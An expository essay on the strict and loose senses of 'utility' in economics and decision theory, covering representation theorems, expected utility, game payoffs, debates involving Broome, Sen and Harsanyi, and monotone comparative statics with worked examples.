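# Utility as a placeholder: reasoning about incentives and games without saying what the agent wants

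## What does "utility" mean in its strict sense?

In economics, decision theory and game theory, utility is a number that records where an option ranks in an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers more. The agent is usually a person, but it may be a firm or a state. In the earlier work of Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarian philosophers after him, utility had to do with pleasure and the absence of pain, which a person could have more or less of. Twentieth-century theorists instead start with the agent's preferences and prove that if these fit together in certain ways, some set of numbers describes them. In the strict sense, utilities are only those numbers. Economists also use the word loosely for whatever someone wants, but this use depends on the strict one.

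### From a ranking to numbers

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, picture an agent's preferences as the answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options, x and y, there is one question with three possible answers: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard the two as equally desirable, which means I am indifferent between them. The answers don't record the agent's reasons or how strongly she feels.

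Her answers form a preference ordering if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that she answers every question. Transitivity means that if she considers x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, she also considers x at least as good as z.

Completeness is a demanding requirement when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is far from obvious that a sensible person must have a view. Transitivity has a better-known defence, the money pump. Suppose someone considers B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to swap C for A. Each trade fits her preferences, but she ends up with A again and less money.

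That is a reason to want transitive preferences, but people often lack them. Osborne and Rubinstein report on a questionnaire of 36 questions about nine holiday packages. Of roughly 1,300 people who had answered by April 2018, only 15% gave fully transitive answers. A quarter of all respondents violated transitivity when comparing three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. The questionnaire is long and tiring, and Osborne and Rubinstein remark that people who learn of such inconsistencies tend to be embarrassed and change their answers. The result is therefore stronger evidence that quick answers violate transitivity than that people reject it as a standard.

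In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The numbers 1 for Amsterdam, 2 for Bangkok and 3 for Cardiff describe her ranking, and so do 0, 5 and 6, or −40, 2 and 1,000. These are ordinal utilities, which carry information only through their order. If a function u describes a ranking and f is any increasing function, then f(u) describes it equally well. Bonanno's *Game Theory* (2015) gives the example of Alice, for whom Mexican food has utility 10 and Japanese food has utility 5. She prefers Mexican food, but this doesn't mean she likes it twice as much, since 100 and −25 would represent the same preference.

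For a finite set of options, ordinal utilities exist exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. To prove they exist for such a ranking, we assign 1 to the option the agent ranks lowest, 2 to the lowest of those that remain, and so on, giving tied options the same number. With infinitely many options this procedure can fail, and some rankings have no utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of an agent who ranks the points of a square by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties.

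Theorists call this kind of result a representation theorem. Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* lists its parts: a set of data, a model containing something unobservable, such as utility, and conditions that the data meet if and only if they are consistent with the model. Often there is also a uniqueness result, which establishes how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers, and for ordinal utility there is a great deal.

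### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Ordinal utilities stop being useful when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one gamble is a coin toss between options with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another is a coin toss between options with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. Changing the 5 to a 10 doesn't change the ranking of the four options or anything about the agent, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble now seems better.

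The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in 1944 by asking about the agent's preferences among gambles as well as among sure things. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had made much the same suggestion in 1926, but his version had far less influence on economists. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a "lottery" is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, such as a bet at roulette. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, also counts a surgical operation that has succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients, since a patient can reasonably act as if she knew the odds.

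The theorem has four conditions, for any lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: the agent holds L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L, or both.
- Transitivity: if she holds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, she holds L at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if she ranks L below M and M below N, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which she is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
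- Independence: if she holds M at least as good as L, she also holds "M with probability p, otherwise N" at least as good as "L with probability p, otherwise N", whatever N and p are.

Stefánsson's fifth condition is a bookkeeping assumption that a lottery whose prizes are tickets for further lotteries counts as equal to a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is that an agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, this is

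EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

She considers L at least as good as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The choice of u is much more restricted than in the ordinal case, since another function v describes the same preferences if and only if v = a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

The traveller shows how to find the numbers. Fix her worst outcome, Amsterdam, at 0 and her best, Cardiff, at 1. Then offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. Say this happens at p = 3/4. Bangkok must then have the same expected utility as the lottery:

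u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

In practice, one would narrow down p by asking the agent a series of questions. Narahari (2012), in *Von Neumann*, gives the worst outcome a utility of 100 and the best 200. If the agent prefers the middle outcome to an even gamble between those two, the middle outcome's utility is above 150. If she prefers a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst to the middle outcome, its utility is below 175. After further questions, she turns out to be indifferent at 70%, so the middle outcome's utility is 170.

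Her answer about Bangkok also determines many of her other preferences. In a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence lets her replace Bangkok with the equivalent lottery, which turns the coin toss into a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. She must therefore prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff, and otherwise Amsterdam, to the coin toss. The general proof likewise reduces every lottery to a single chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

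Starting from 1 and 5 in place of 0 and 1 would have put Bangkok at 4. The two scales give the same order, and on both, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Utilities of this kind are cardinal, meaning that the ratios of differences between them carry information too. A nonlinear change of scale destroys that information. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Theory* compares an agent whose utility for x dollars is x with one whose utility is √x. The two agree about every sure sum, since both want more money. But if they can choose between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, the first compares 40 with an expected utility of 50 and gambles, while the second compares about 6.3 with 5 and takes the $40.

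People have objected to both continuity and independence. Continuity implies that a person would accept some small enough probability of death to gain $10, and many people deny this. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

Independence is more disputed, because of an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option, and here many people switch to the gamble. Within each choice, those tickets pay the same under both options, so independence implies that they should not affect which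 option a person prefers. No utilities for $0, $2,400 and $2,500 fit both preferences. Stefánsson reports that most economists still accept expected utility as the standard for rational choice, even where they reject it as a description of behaviour, while a number of philosophers, himself included, think the Allais pattern can be rational. Whether or not it is rational, a person who chooses this way has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, even if she has definite wishes.

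### What the numbers do not mean

The traveller's 3/4 describes her preferences, and the theorem doesn't justify reading it as an amount of pleasure. Economists write that an agent "can be represented as" maximising expected utility because she need not have anything in mind that corresponds to the number. Bangkok has a higher utility than Amsterdam because she prefers it, not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* introduces utility as a ranking of subjective welfare, but a traveller who chose holidays purely to please her mother would get her numbers by the same procedure. Utility also differs from money. In Narahari's example, a hundred rupees matter far more to a desperately poor person than to a rich one.

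Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the differences measure how strongly she wants things. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that every extra pound is worth the same to them. One eagerly accepts an even gamble between winning and losing £100 and the other refuses it, only because the first enjoys gambling and the second detests it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern approach has to represent the refusal as a curve in the second person's utility for money, just as it would if extra pounds did matter less to her. It is safer to read utility differences as a summary of which gambles an agent will take. Treating them as strengths of desire requires a further argument.

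Utility has no natural zero either. Amsterdam got 0 on one scale and 1 on the other, and neither number means it is worthless or good. Celsius and Fahrenheit also have arbitrary zeros, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

The numbers also can't be used to compare one person with another. Suppose a second traveller has the same ranking and is also indifferent at 3/4. One of them might be thrilled to go to Cardiff, while the other might merely dislike it less than the alternatives. Both would give the same answers, so the answers don't show who would gain more from the trip.

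### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

People seldom know the odds outside casinos. Leonard Savage, a statistician, showed in 1954 that a person's preferences can determine probabilities as well as utilities. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. If her preferences among all such uncertain acts meet Savage's conditions, they fix a single set of probabilities for her, and utilities that are unique in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* caution that these probabilities and utilities need not be the beliefs and desires she actually has.

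Game theory deals with cases where the uncertainty comes from other people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a river with three bridges. One is safe, one has a 10% chance of a fatal rockfall, and one has a 20% chance of a deadly cobra. A hiker only has to compare these risks. A fugitive with an armed pursuer on the far bank has a harder problem, because the pursuer is trying to work out which bridge the fugitive will pick.

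Each player in a game has a set of strategies, and one strategy from each player fixes an outcome. Players, strategies and outcomes together make up a game form (Bonanno calls it a game-frame). A game also includes each player's ranking of the outcomes, usually written as payoffs. A payoff is the utility of an outcome for a player. One number per player per outcome is enough, whatever the players expect of each other, because given any belief about the others, each strategy is a lottery over outcomes, and the payoffs determine its expected utility.

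The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob are in custody, and each can cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by giving evidence. In the version in Brilliant's *Game Theory*, each serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. So far this is only a game form. If each cares only about shortening their own sentence, we can write their payoffs as 3 for no prison, 2 for one year, 1 for two years and 0 for three. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

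| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore her strictly dominant strategy, meaning it gives her a higher payoff than any other strategy whatever Bob does. (A weakly dominant strategy never does worse than any alternative but may sometimes tie.) Bob's position is the same, so both defect, and both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

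Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy alone. Many games have equilibria without any dominant strategy. If two friends want above all to spend the evening together but favour different places, each friend's best choice depends on where the other is going, and meeting at either place is an equilibrium. The fugitive's game has no equilibrium in which both sides settle on a particular bridge, because the fugitive would want to switch if they chose the same bridge, and the pursuer would want to switch if they chose different ones. In equilibrium, both choose at random with particular probabilities. Working out those probabilities requires comparing lotteries, so the payoffs must be cardinal.

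## How does the looser use differ from the strict one?

Most people who write about utility have nothing as definite as the pursuer's cardinal payoffs. They haven't offered anyone a choice of lotteries, and the worker, voter or firm they have in mind is often imaginary. Whether this matters depends on how they use the word. They may be reporting numbers derived from preferences they know, asserting only that some such numbers exist, proving a result for every utility function of a certain kind, or illustrating a point with made-up numbers or a phrase like "gets utility from".

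### One worker and four kinds of statement

A warehouse worker normally earns $160 for an eight-hour shift. Her manager offers her a ten-hour shift for $200, and she can also take the day off without pay.

Suppose we know the worker's preferences. She likes the ten-hour shift best and the day off least, and she is indifferent between her usual shift and a lottery with an 80% chance of the ten-hour shift and a 20% chance of the day off. If we set the utility of the day off at 0 and that of the ten-hour shift at 1, her usual shift has utility 0.8. A writer who reports this number is using "utility" strictly and is committed to the claims that these are really the worker's preferences, that they meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that she will act on them in choices she hasn't yet faced. For example, she should prefer her usual shift to the same lottery with only a 70% chance of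 the ten-hour shift. If she takes that gamble instead, either the number was wrong or her preferences have changed.

It is much safer to say that she has some utility function, and that she will take the longer shift if it has the higher utility. This commits the writer to her ranking being complete and transitive and, if the writer also brings in expected utility, to continuity and independence. The statement is false of a worker who can't compare $40 with two hours at home, or whose preferences run in a circle. But it fits a worker who accepts just as well as one who refuses, so it gives the manager no help in filling the shift. (Whether it explains anything, when some function can be found to fit almost any behaviour, is a separate problem.)

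A writer can get further by proving something. Let u(m, h) be the worker's utility when she earns m dollars for h hours, and assume only that u rises with m when h stays the same. Suppose she is willing to take the longer shift at $200, and the manager then raises the pay for that shift to $220 and changes nothing else. Her willingness at $200 means that

u(200, 10) ≥ u(160, 8)

and since she prefers more money for the same hours,

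u(220, 10) > u(200, 10) ≥ u(160, 8)

So the raise can't turn her acceptance into a refusal. The proof holds whether she hates the work or enjoys it, and whether she means to spend the money on herself or give it away. A result's admissible class is the set of functions for which the writer claims it holds, and here that includes every function that increases with money at fixed hours. The writer assumes that the worker's own function belongs to this class, but it may not. She might take the extra $20 as a sign that the work is dangerous, or resent the manager for trying to buy her evening. The proof also doesn't establish whether she was willing to work for $200 in the first place.

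Finally, a textbook might tell us that the worker gets 10 units of utility from the extra pay and loses 7 by missing her evening, so she accepts. Nobody measured the 10 or the 7. The writer claims only that such a worker could exist and that the lesson would hold with different numbers. But readers may start calculating with them. Even the subtraction assumes that the money is worth as much to her without a free evening to spend it in, which is a real claim about her preferences. "Gets utility from" also makes utility sound like something the money gives off. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Game Theory* is more carefully worded, saying that a person who adores pickles "associates higher utility with" states of the world where she eats more of them. Even so, the entry concedes that such examples suggest a measure of psychological fulfilment.

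We learn something definite about what this worker wants only from the reported 0.8. In the other three statements, "utility" stands for whatever she wants, so "placeholder utility" is a convenient name for it. This looser use need not be careless. The proof about the raise is as rigorous as the derivation of the 0.8, and it requires much less information.

### How the word lost its content

In ordinary English, utility means usefulness. Bentham narrowed it to the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", a definition the philosopher Broome quotes in *Utility* (1991). In Bentham's sense, a coat has utility and its wearer gets the benefit. The economist William Stanley Jevons adopted this definition in the 1870s, but according to Broome, economists after him came to use a person's "utility" to mean the good she received.

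Utility meant some sort of good, but which sort remained vague. Bentham treated benefit and pleasure as the same thing. *Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept* (2025) gives the example of a dentist's drill, which brings plenty of benefit but hardly any pleasure. The economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would measure pleasure directly, while his younger contemporary Vilfredo Pareto worked with the order of a person's preferences. Arthur Cecil Pigou complained that his fellow economists were using a word that suggested satisfaction when they meant intensity of desire. The price a person will pay for a thing shows how much she wants it, not how satisfied she will be once she has it. In a passage quoted by Benicourt (2008) in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, Pigou proposed calling this "desiredness", a word with no ethical overtones,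 but the name didn't catch on.

Economists settled on the ordinal sense in the 1930s, when they found that they could analyse consumers' choices using only rankings. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* calls this the "ordinalist revolution". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists had realised that they mainly cared about how demand for a good declines as people get more of it, and whether the cause was satiety or something else didn't matter for this purpose. Behaviourism was also in fashion, and behaviourists distrusted quantities that nobody could observe. In 1938 Paul Samuelson redefined utility in terms of choice, and by the 1950s the redefinition was standard. On this definition, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable.

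Many theorists still like this definition because it applies to a bear, a bee, a firm or a country as well as to a person. An agent doesn't have to feel anything or have a human mind. The placeholder can stand for different things in different cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests expected evolutionary fitness for an animal and income per head for a country. The trade-off for this generality is that "agents maximise their utility" becomes true by definition, as Samuelson's followers intend.

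The older meanings of utility survived alongside the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account starts with subjective welfare and moves to Samuelson's definition within a page, and a reader who remembers only the opening will read every later payoff as a level of welfare.

### Thin and thick rationality

Political scientists draw a related distinction based on how much a theory assumes about what people want. *The Theory of Choice* (McCarty and Meirowitz, 2007) defines behaviour as thinly rational if it is consistent with complete and transitive preferences, which assumes little or nothing about the content of human desires. In a thick account, the analyst also specifies concrete goals, such as wealth, status or fame.

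By the thin standard, the warehouse worker is equally rational if she takes the longer shift to pay her rent, turns it down to sing in a choir, or turns it down to annoy her manager. A thick theorist who assumes she wants as much income as possible predicts that she will take the shift, which is a bolder prediction and would be false if she chose the choir.

The proof about the raise falls between the strict and looser uses. It assumes that the worker prefers more money to less when her hours stay the same, though not that she cares about money most, or even much. Completeness and transitivity don't imply this preference, so someone who says "I am assuming nothing about her preferences except that they are consistent" and then concludes that the raise can't deter her has made an undeclared assumption. Many results that seem to assume little contain a similar one, which readers can find by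 asking which utility functions the writer would have to exclude.

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, draws a similar line between assumptions about process and assumptions about content. Almost all economists accept the process assumption that people act on their own desires, in ways that serve those desires well given what they believe. It covers a desire to help a stranger as easily as a desire for a pay rise. Pettit finds that economists usually add a content assumption, that people generally give their own interests more weight than other people's when the two conflict. One of his examples is the prediction that fewer people will take their litter to the bin as doing so becomes more difficult. But that prediction doesn't depend on selfishness. Someone who cares only about the park may also have flowers to plant there, and a longer walk to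 the bin leaves her less time for them. Pettit is right that economists often have self-regarding people in mind, and it is worth checking in each case whether the conclusion depends on it.

### One word for preference and for benefit

In his 1991 article, Broome complained about the effects of this history, arguing that economists use "utility" both for the value of a function that represents a person's preferences and for the person's own good. He has since restated the case in *Lessons from economics* and extended it to moral philosophers, many of whom have also come to use the word in both ways.

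Both meanings appear in standard economics. The theory of consumers, markets and games needs only the representation of preferences. But when economists judge policies, they often write a social welfare function

W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

where each u is the utility of one member of society. They call the function "utilitarian" if it simply adds the u's up, and utilitarianism is the view that value is the sum of people's wellbeing. Here the u's have to be amounts of wellbeing. With the same letter in both places, it is easy to slide from "she prefers it" to "it is better for her" without giving an argument.

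In *Utility: Part I*, the economist Friedman gives a case where the two uses lead to different conclusions. Suppose you are going to die in six months. Months of knowing this would be very unpleasant, so if utility means happiness, you are almost certainly better off not knowing. Yet many people would ask their doctor to tell them, because they have things to say to their children and work to finish. In the economist's sense, the warning has the higher utility for them. Friedman takes the philosopher's sense of utility to be close to happiness. One of his readers objected that philosophers mean wellbeing, which on some theories includes more than how a person feels. On those theories the warning might well be good for the patient, though the patient's choice alone doesn't settle which theory is right.

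Broome thinks the confusion does more harm once chance comes in. Many economists assume that a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures her good cardinally. In symbols, if w is how good an outcome is for her, they assume that

u = a·w + b

where a is positive. Broome calls this Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have relied on it in 1738. It implies that one unit of benefit for certain is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two units or none. Many people would think the certain unit better, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves room for them. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her good. The certain unit then has utility 1, and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.71. She meets all of the theorem's conditions and refuses the gamble, and u is not a straight-line function of w.

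Broome thinks people believe the hypothesis because the word "utility" misleads them. By the definition of utility, people who satisfy the theorem's conditions are neutral about risks to their utility. Anyone who also uses "utility" to mean a person's good will conclude that these people are neutral about risks to their good. Broome recommends writing "good", "wellbeing" or "benefit" for that meaning and keeping "utility" for the theory of preference.

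The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied to Broome the same year in *Utility: Ideas and Terminology* (1991), and Broome answered in *A Reply to Sen* (1991). *Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept* cites Sen's reply on the difficulty of comparing and adding up utilities when the word covers several things. In books from before and after the exchange, Sen accepts that the word has several meanings. In the passages that Benicourt collects, "utility" means happiness or pleasure in classical utilitarianism, and the fulfilment of desire, or some representation of choice, in modern versions. This suggests that writers could keep the word's several meanings and say which one applies, a different policy from Broome's.

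Benicourt's criticism shows how hard that policy is to follow. She objects that Sen traces the desire-fulfilment version back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who, as she quotes him, defined utilitarianism by the greatest happiness and happiness by pleasure. She thinks Sen himself confused the "utility" that economists use to describe behaviour with the "utility" that utilitarians use to judge it, which is much the same mistake that Broome finds in economists.

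### The dispute over Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows how much can depend on this ambiguity. Greaves sets out its three assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. First, each person's ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for that person, meets the conditions of expected utility theory. Second, so does the overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for everyone taken together. Third, if one lottery is at least as good as another for each person, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that, with suitably chosen scales, the overall ranking orders lotteries by the sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

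Harsanyi thought this proved utilitarianism. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that the theorem is about sums of strict utilities, whereas utilitarians want to maximize the sum of wellbeing. The economist Kenneth Arrow had made a similar point in 1951 about von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale. He wrote that if the scale had ethical authority, "the tastes of individuals for gambling" would govern the distribution of income.

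Suppose that wellbeing comes in units and that two workers, Ana and Ben, can each have 0, 1 or 2. Set each worker's utility at 0 for no units and 1 for two. Ben doesn't mind risk and is indifferent between one unit for certain and an even chance of two or none, so his utility for one unit is 0.5. Ana is more cautious and would need a 70% chance of two units to accept the gamble, so her utility for one unit is 0.7. If both have nothing and their manager has one unit to hand out, total wellbeing is the same whoever gets it, but on these scales the sum of utilities is higher if Ana does, only because she likes risk less.

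Harsanyi argued that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities express how important various goals are to a person, not just her attitude to risk. Broome considers this a bad argument from the meaning of the word "utility", because the theorem defines utilities by the gambles a person will take.

Greaves has a better defence. The story about Ana and Ben depends on wellbeing already having units, so that going from 0 to 1 is as large a gain as going from 1 to 2. But before decision theory, she argues, words like "wellbeing" and "happiness" didn't pick out any one cardinal scale. There were several ways of turning a ranking of lives into quantities, and the early utilitarians hadn't chosen between them. Harsanyi proposed one and showed that, on that reading, utilitarianism follows from his assumptions. If Greaves is right, he didn't confuse strict utility with an independent quantity, because there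 was no definite quantity to confuse it with, and the dispute is largely about words.

Others still think there is something independent to measure. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, derives a measure of welfare from rankings alone that differs from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. On this account, utility combines a person's welfare with her attitude to risks in her welfare. Dietrich concludes that Harsanyi's theorem then supports prioritarianism, the view that benefits count for more when they go to people who are worse off. Greaves could reply that this is one more way of fixing a scale that the word "wellbeing" leaves open. But if two reasonable ways of fixing the scale lead to different views about who should get a benefit, choosing between them is more than a choice of words.

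Mongin and Pivato (2018) are more concerned that Harsanyi's results extend badly to Savage's framework, where people form their own probabilities. Economists regard that framework as standard, so the problem affects any use of the theorems, including those unrelated to utilitarianism.

The warehouse worker's 0.8 implies the same choices whether or not it measures her wellbeing, so the dispute doesn't affect the prediction about her. It matters when someone wants to add her number to her colleagues', or to argue that the longer shift would be good for her.

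### Two boys and two apples

What a person prefers can also differ from what benefits them when no risk is involved, as in an example of Sen's that Pettit retells. Two boys, Nasty and Nice, are to have one apple each, and one apple is bigger. Nasty wants the big one, whoever hands them out. Nice prefers the small one if he is in charge, because he feels he ought to give the big one away, but he would like the big one if Nasty is in charge.

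Nasty gets the big apple whoever is in charge. If Nasty is in charge, he keeps it, and Nice doesn't get what he wanted. If Nice is in charge, he gives it away, and both boys get what they prefer. Many economists consider it uncontroversial that a change is an improvement if it satisfies more preferences and leaves none worse satisfied. By that test, we should put Nice in charge. Pettit thinks this is crazy, since it amounts to punishing Nice for being nice.

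Nice's preference for being in charge doesn't establish that he gains from it, though he may gain by getting to act as he thinks he should. If we count every preference he satisfies as a benefit to him, then no sacrifice he willingly makes can leave him worse off, which means it isn't a sacrifice. Pettit concludes that the economists' test is plausible only for self-regarding preferences, and that those who find it obvious must have only such preferences in view. Likewise, the warehouse worker may take the longer shift only so that a sick colleague can go home, in which case we couldn't infer from its higher utility whether it is better for her.

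Psychologists and economists have tried to separate preference from feeling by giving them different names. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an outcome "experienced utility" and the preference or desire for it "decision utility". They argue that decision utility is a poor guide to what living with an illness is like, even though economists' usual methods of valuing health depend on it. Some researchers claim that particular areas of the brain literally compute utility. The philosopher Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, begins from the traditional view of utility as a representation of preferences. On that view, finding a brain signal that matched the utility numbers would be interesting, but the numbers would represent preferences even if no one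 found such a signal.

### Metaphor or exact tool?

People who use the word outside economics have also argued about its status. In *Against utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Qiaochu urged others to stop talking about utility functions when discussing human ethics. Qiaochu considered them an occasionally useful metaphor at best, and warned that some people come to believe they know their own utility function, then say or do bizarre things because of what it seems to imply.

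One reply was that a utility function is "more than a metaphor", since any consistent preferences that respect probability must have that structure. Qiaochu answered that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is weaker than it looks, because real people don't know probabilities and utilities to arbitrary precision and can't compute them in time to act. Another contributor correctly pointed out that the theorem doesn't assume they can. An agent would need those abilities to make decisions by calculating with an explicit utility function, but the theorem only gives the conditions under which a function describes an agent's preferences. This doesn't resolve Qiaochu's worry about people who think they know their own utility functions, because a person wouldn't know hers even if the theorem applied to her.

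A later commenter came closest to settling the matter, arguing that utility used as a metaphor can give a discussion some structure but can't support strong conclusions. Utility does support derivations when used as an exact mathematical tool, but only where its preconditions hold. The mistake is to mix the two uses and believe that an exact formulation has solved a practical problem. A manager makes this mistake by inventing utilities of 10 for accepting the longer shift and 7 for refusing it, then reporting that the worker gains 3 units by accepting.

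A third option is to reason exactly about a whole class of utility functions while knowing very little about a particular person's. The proof about the raise is exact, and the manager can use it without knowing the worker's utility function, provided that the worker prefers more money for the same hours.

"Utility function" has other uses that are easy to confuse. It may refer to what someone ultimately values, such as her family's happiness, or to how she weighs particular things, such as a dollar against a headache. It may describe the preferences an observer thinks she has now, or guess at those she would have after long reflection. It can also be a formula that a computer program maximises, whether or not it matches anybody's values. If two people disagree about whether the worker "has a utility function", they should first check that they mean the same thing by the term.

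The looser use has no agreed name. Broome's "expectational utility" refers to the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers. "Decision utility" refers to a preference or desire, and Pigou's "desiredness" to how strong a desire is. "Metaphor" suits the invented 10 and 7 but not the u in the proof, which stands for any function that increases with money. "Placeholder utility" describes both, though it is not an established term.

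## How can we predict a response to an incentive without knowing what the agent wants?

The proof about the warehouse worker's raise was easy because the raise improved one of her options and left the others alone. Most changes affect many options at once. If a town starts charging households for each bag of rubbish, putting out one bag costs a little more and putting out six costs a lot more. We can still predict which way a household will respond, whatever it thinks about rubbish, but we have to assume more than that people like having money.

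### A charge and two inequalities

Suppose a household chooses a, the number of bags it puts out each week, and pays t dollars per bag. Let v(a) be what putting out a bags is worth to the household in dollars, before it pays the charge. It chooses the a that makes

v(a) − ta

as large as possible. The function v can have any shape. The household may be keen composters or may throw everything away, and a seventh bag may be worth more to it than the sixth.

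Let a be a best choice when the charge is t, and a′ a best choice when the charge is t′. At the charge t, the household does at least as well with a as with a′:

v(a) − ta ≥ v(a′) − ta′

At the charge t′, it does at least as well with a′ as with a:

v(a′) − t′a′ ≥ v(a) − t′a

When we add the two inequalities, v(a) and v(a′) appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is

−ta − t′a′ ≥ −ta′ − t′a

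which rearranges to

(t′ − t)(a − a′) ≥ 0

If the charge has gone up, t′ − t is positive, so a − a′ can't be negative. The household never puts out more bags at the higher charge.

Suppose the household puts out four bags when the charge is $1 a bag. Two more bags must be worth at most $2 to it, or it would have put out six. At $3 a bag, the extra two would cost $6, so it has even less reason to put out six. Its first choice establishes the $2 limit, and we don't need to know anything else about what it wants. But we can't tell how far it will cut back. It may stay at four bags or go down to none, and the town would need evidence about v to estimate that.

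The proof uses two assumptions about the charge. One is that the household subtracts it at a constant rate, so that a dollar matters equally however many dollars it has left. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. They fit a small charge on a comfortable household, but not a family that spends everything it has on food. Suppose a family has $12 for six meals and wants as many of them as possible to include meat. A bread meal costs $1 and a meat meal $3, so it buys three of each. If bread meals go up to $1.50, the family can afford only two meat meals and has to buy four bread meals. It buys more bread because bread has become more expensive. (Demand for a good can also fall with its price among people who choose at random, but that result depends on their budgets and not on this proof.)

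The other assumption is that v doesn't change with the charge. The values of v cancel only if v is the same in both inequalities. If the charge changes what the bags are worth to the household, the household may put out more bags after the charge goes up.

### Single crossing

The same reasoning covers changes other than charges. Let f(x, t) be the value to an agent of choosing x in circumstances t. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, defines f as having increasing differences if, for any two choices x and y with y the higher, and any rise in circumstances from t to t′,

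f(y, t′) − f(x, t′) ≥ f(y, t) − f(x, t)

In words, the gain from moving to a higher choice never shrinks as t rises. The agent's best choice therefore never falls as t rises. If several choices tie for best, neither the highest nor the lowest of them falls. Sarver credits the result to Topkis (1978). The proof combines two optimality conditions, as the proof about rubbish does.

One of Sarver's examples is a monopolist whose cost of producing x units, C(x, t), depends on a parameter t. If it can sell x units at a price of P(x) each, its profit is P(x)x − C(x, t). Suppose a rise in t makes each additional unit cheaper to produce. The monopolist then has no reason to cut its output, whatever the shape of demand. An older method reaches this conclusion with calculus, but it requires profit to be a smooth, strictly concave function of output. The usual way to guarantee this is to restrict the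 shape of demand, which Sarver considers unrealistic. In this example we know that the firm wants profit, but we leave open how its customers will respond to the price.

Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a weaker condition that also works. A function f has the single-crossing property if, whenever y > x and t′ > t,

f(y, t) ≥ f(x, t) implies f(y, t′) ≥ f(x, t′)

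and the same is true with > in place of ≥ on both sides. So if the higher choice is at least as good as the lower one, it remains so as t rises. When the agent chooses a single quantity, this is exactly the condition we need. If f has the property, the best choice never falls as t rises. If f lacks it, we can find a set of options from which the best choice does fall. For an agent who chooses several quantities at once, Milgrom and Shannon add a condition to make sure that the choices reinforce one another, as when a firm that gains from more advertising at a low output also gains from it at a high one.

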